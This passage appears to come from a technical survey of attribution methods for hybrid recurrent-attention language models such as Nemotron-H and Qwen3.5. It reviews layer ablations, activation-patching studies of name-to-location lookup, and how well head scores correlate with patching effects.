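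### Published results on hybrid models

A general, non-exhaustive literature search found no study that propagates attribution scores backward through a hybrid language model. The Qwen Team's split comes closest. In a 20-layer test model, the first recurrent layer supplied 2% of the input to the attention layer at depth 15 when the model had a single residual stream, and 14% when it had four branches. These shares measure vector lengths, so they do not show whether a contribution helped or hurt any particular prediction.

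Ablating whole layer types doesn't help much either. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that removing the recurrent layers from Qwen3.5 multiplies its perplexity by more than 35,000, while removing the attention layers multiplies it by about 82. But the model has three times as many recurrent layers as attention layers, and it stops working when either type is removed.

*The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) offers a better basis for testing attribution. The researchers gave models a list of facts such as "the ball belongs to Alice" and "Alice is in the garden", then asked where the ball was. To answer, a model must first work out "Alice", then use it to look up the place. The researchers copied the last token's residual vector from one story into another, where Alice was somewhere else, and measured which place the model then favoured.

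In Nemotron-H, an earlier NVIDIA hybrid, only 4 of the 28 token-mixing layers use attention, but they accounted for 95% of the step from "Alice" to the answer. Recurrent layers carried "Alice" to the attention layer that looked up her location. Replacing the recurrent layers' outputs with outputs from a story about Bob switched part of the lookup to Bob's location. The same happened in all four hybrids tested this way.

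The recurrent layers can get credit for this role only through the query path, so freezing the attention weights would hide it. A combined backward pass should give higher scores to the recurrent layers that carry the name than to Kale and colleagues' matched control layers, at least when the target is the difference between the two places' logits.

The recurrent memory can also supply the answer. In four of seven hybrids, writing a different fact into the memory of the recurrent layers after the last attention layer multiplied the odds of that fact being the answer by 1.3 to 2.7. The name determined which fact these layers retrieved, so freezing their readout would give the name no credit, as in associative recall.

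Jantsch and colleagues scored all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, a dense model, on indirect object identification and compared the scores with each head's effect under activation patching. The correlation was 0.80, and the two rankings shared 14 of their top 20 heads. Repeating this on the attention heads of a hybrid such as Nemotron 3 Nano would take few patching runs, because it has only 192 of them. Its 1,472 Mamba-2 heads could be tested the same way.
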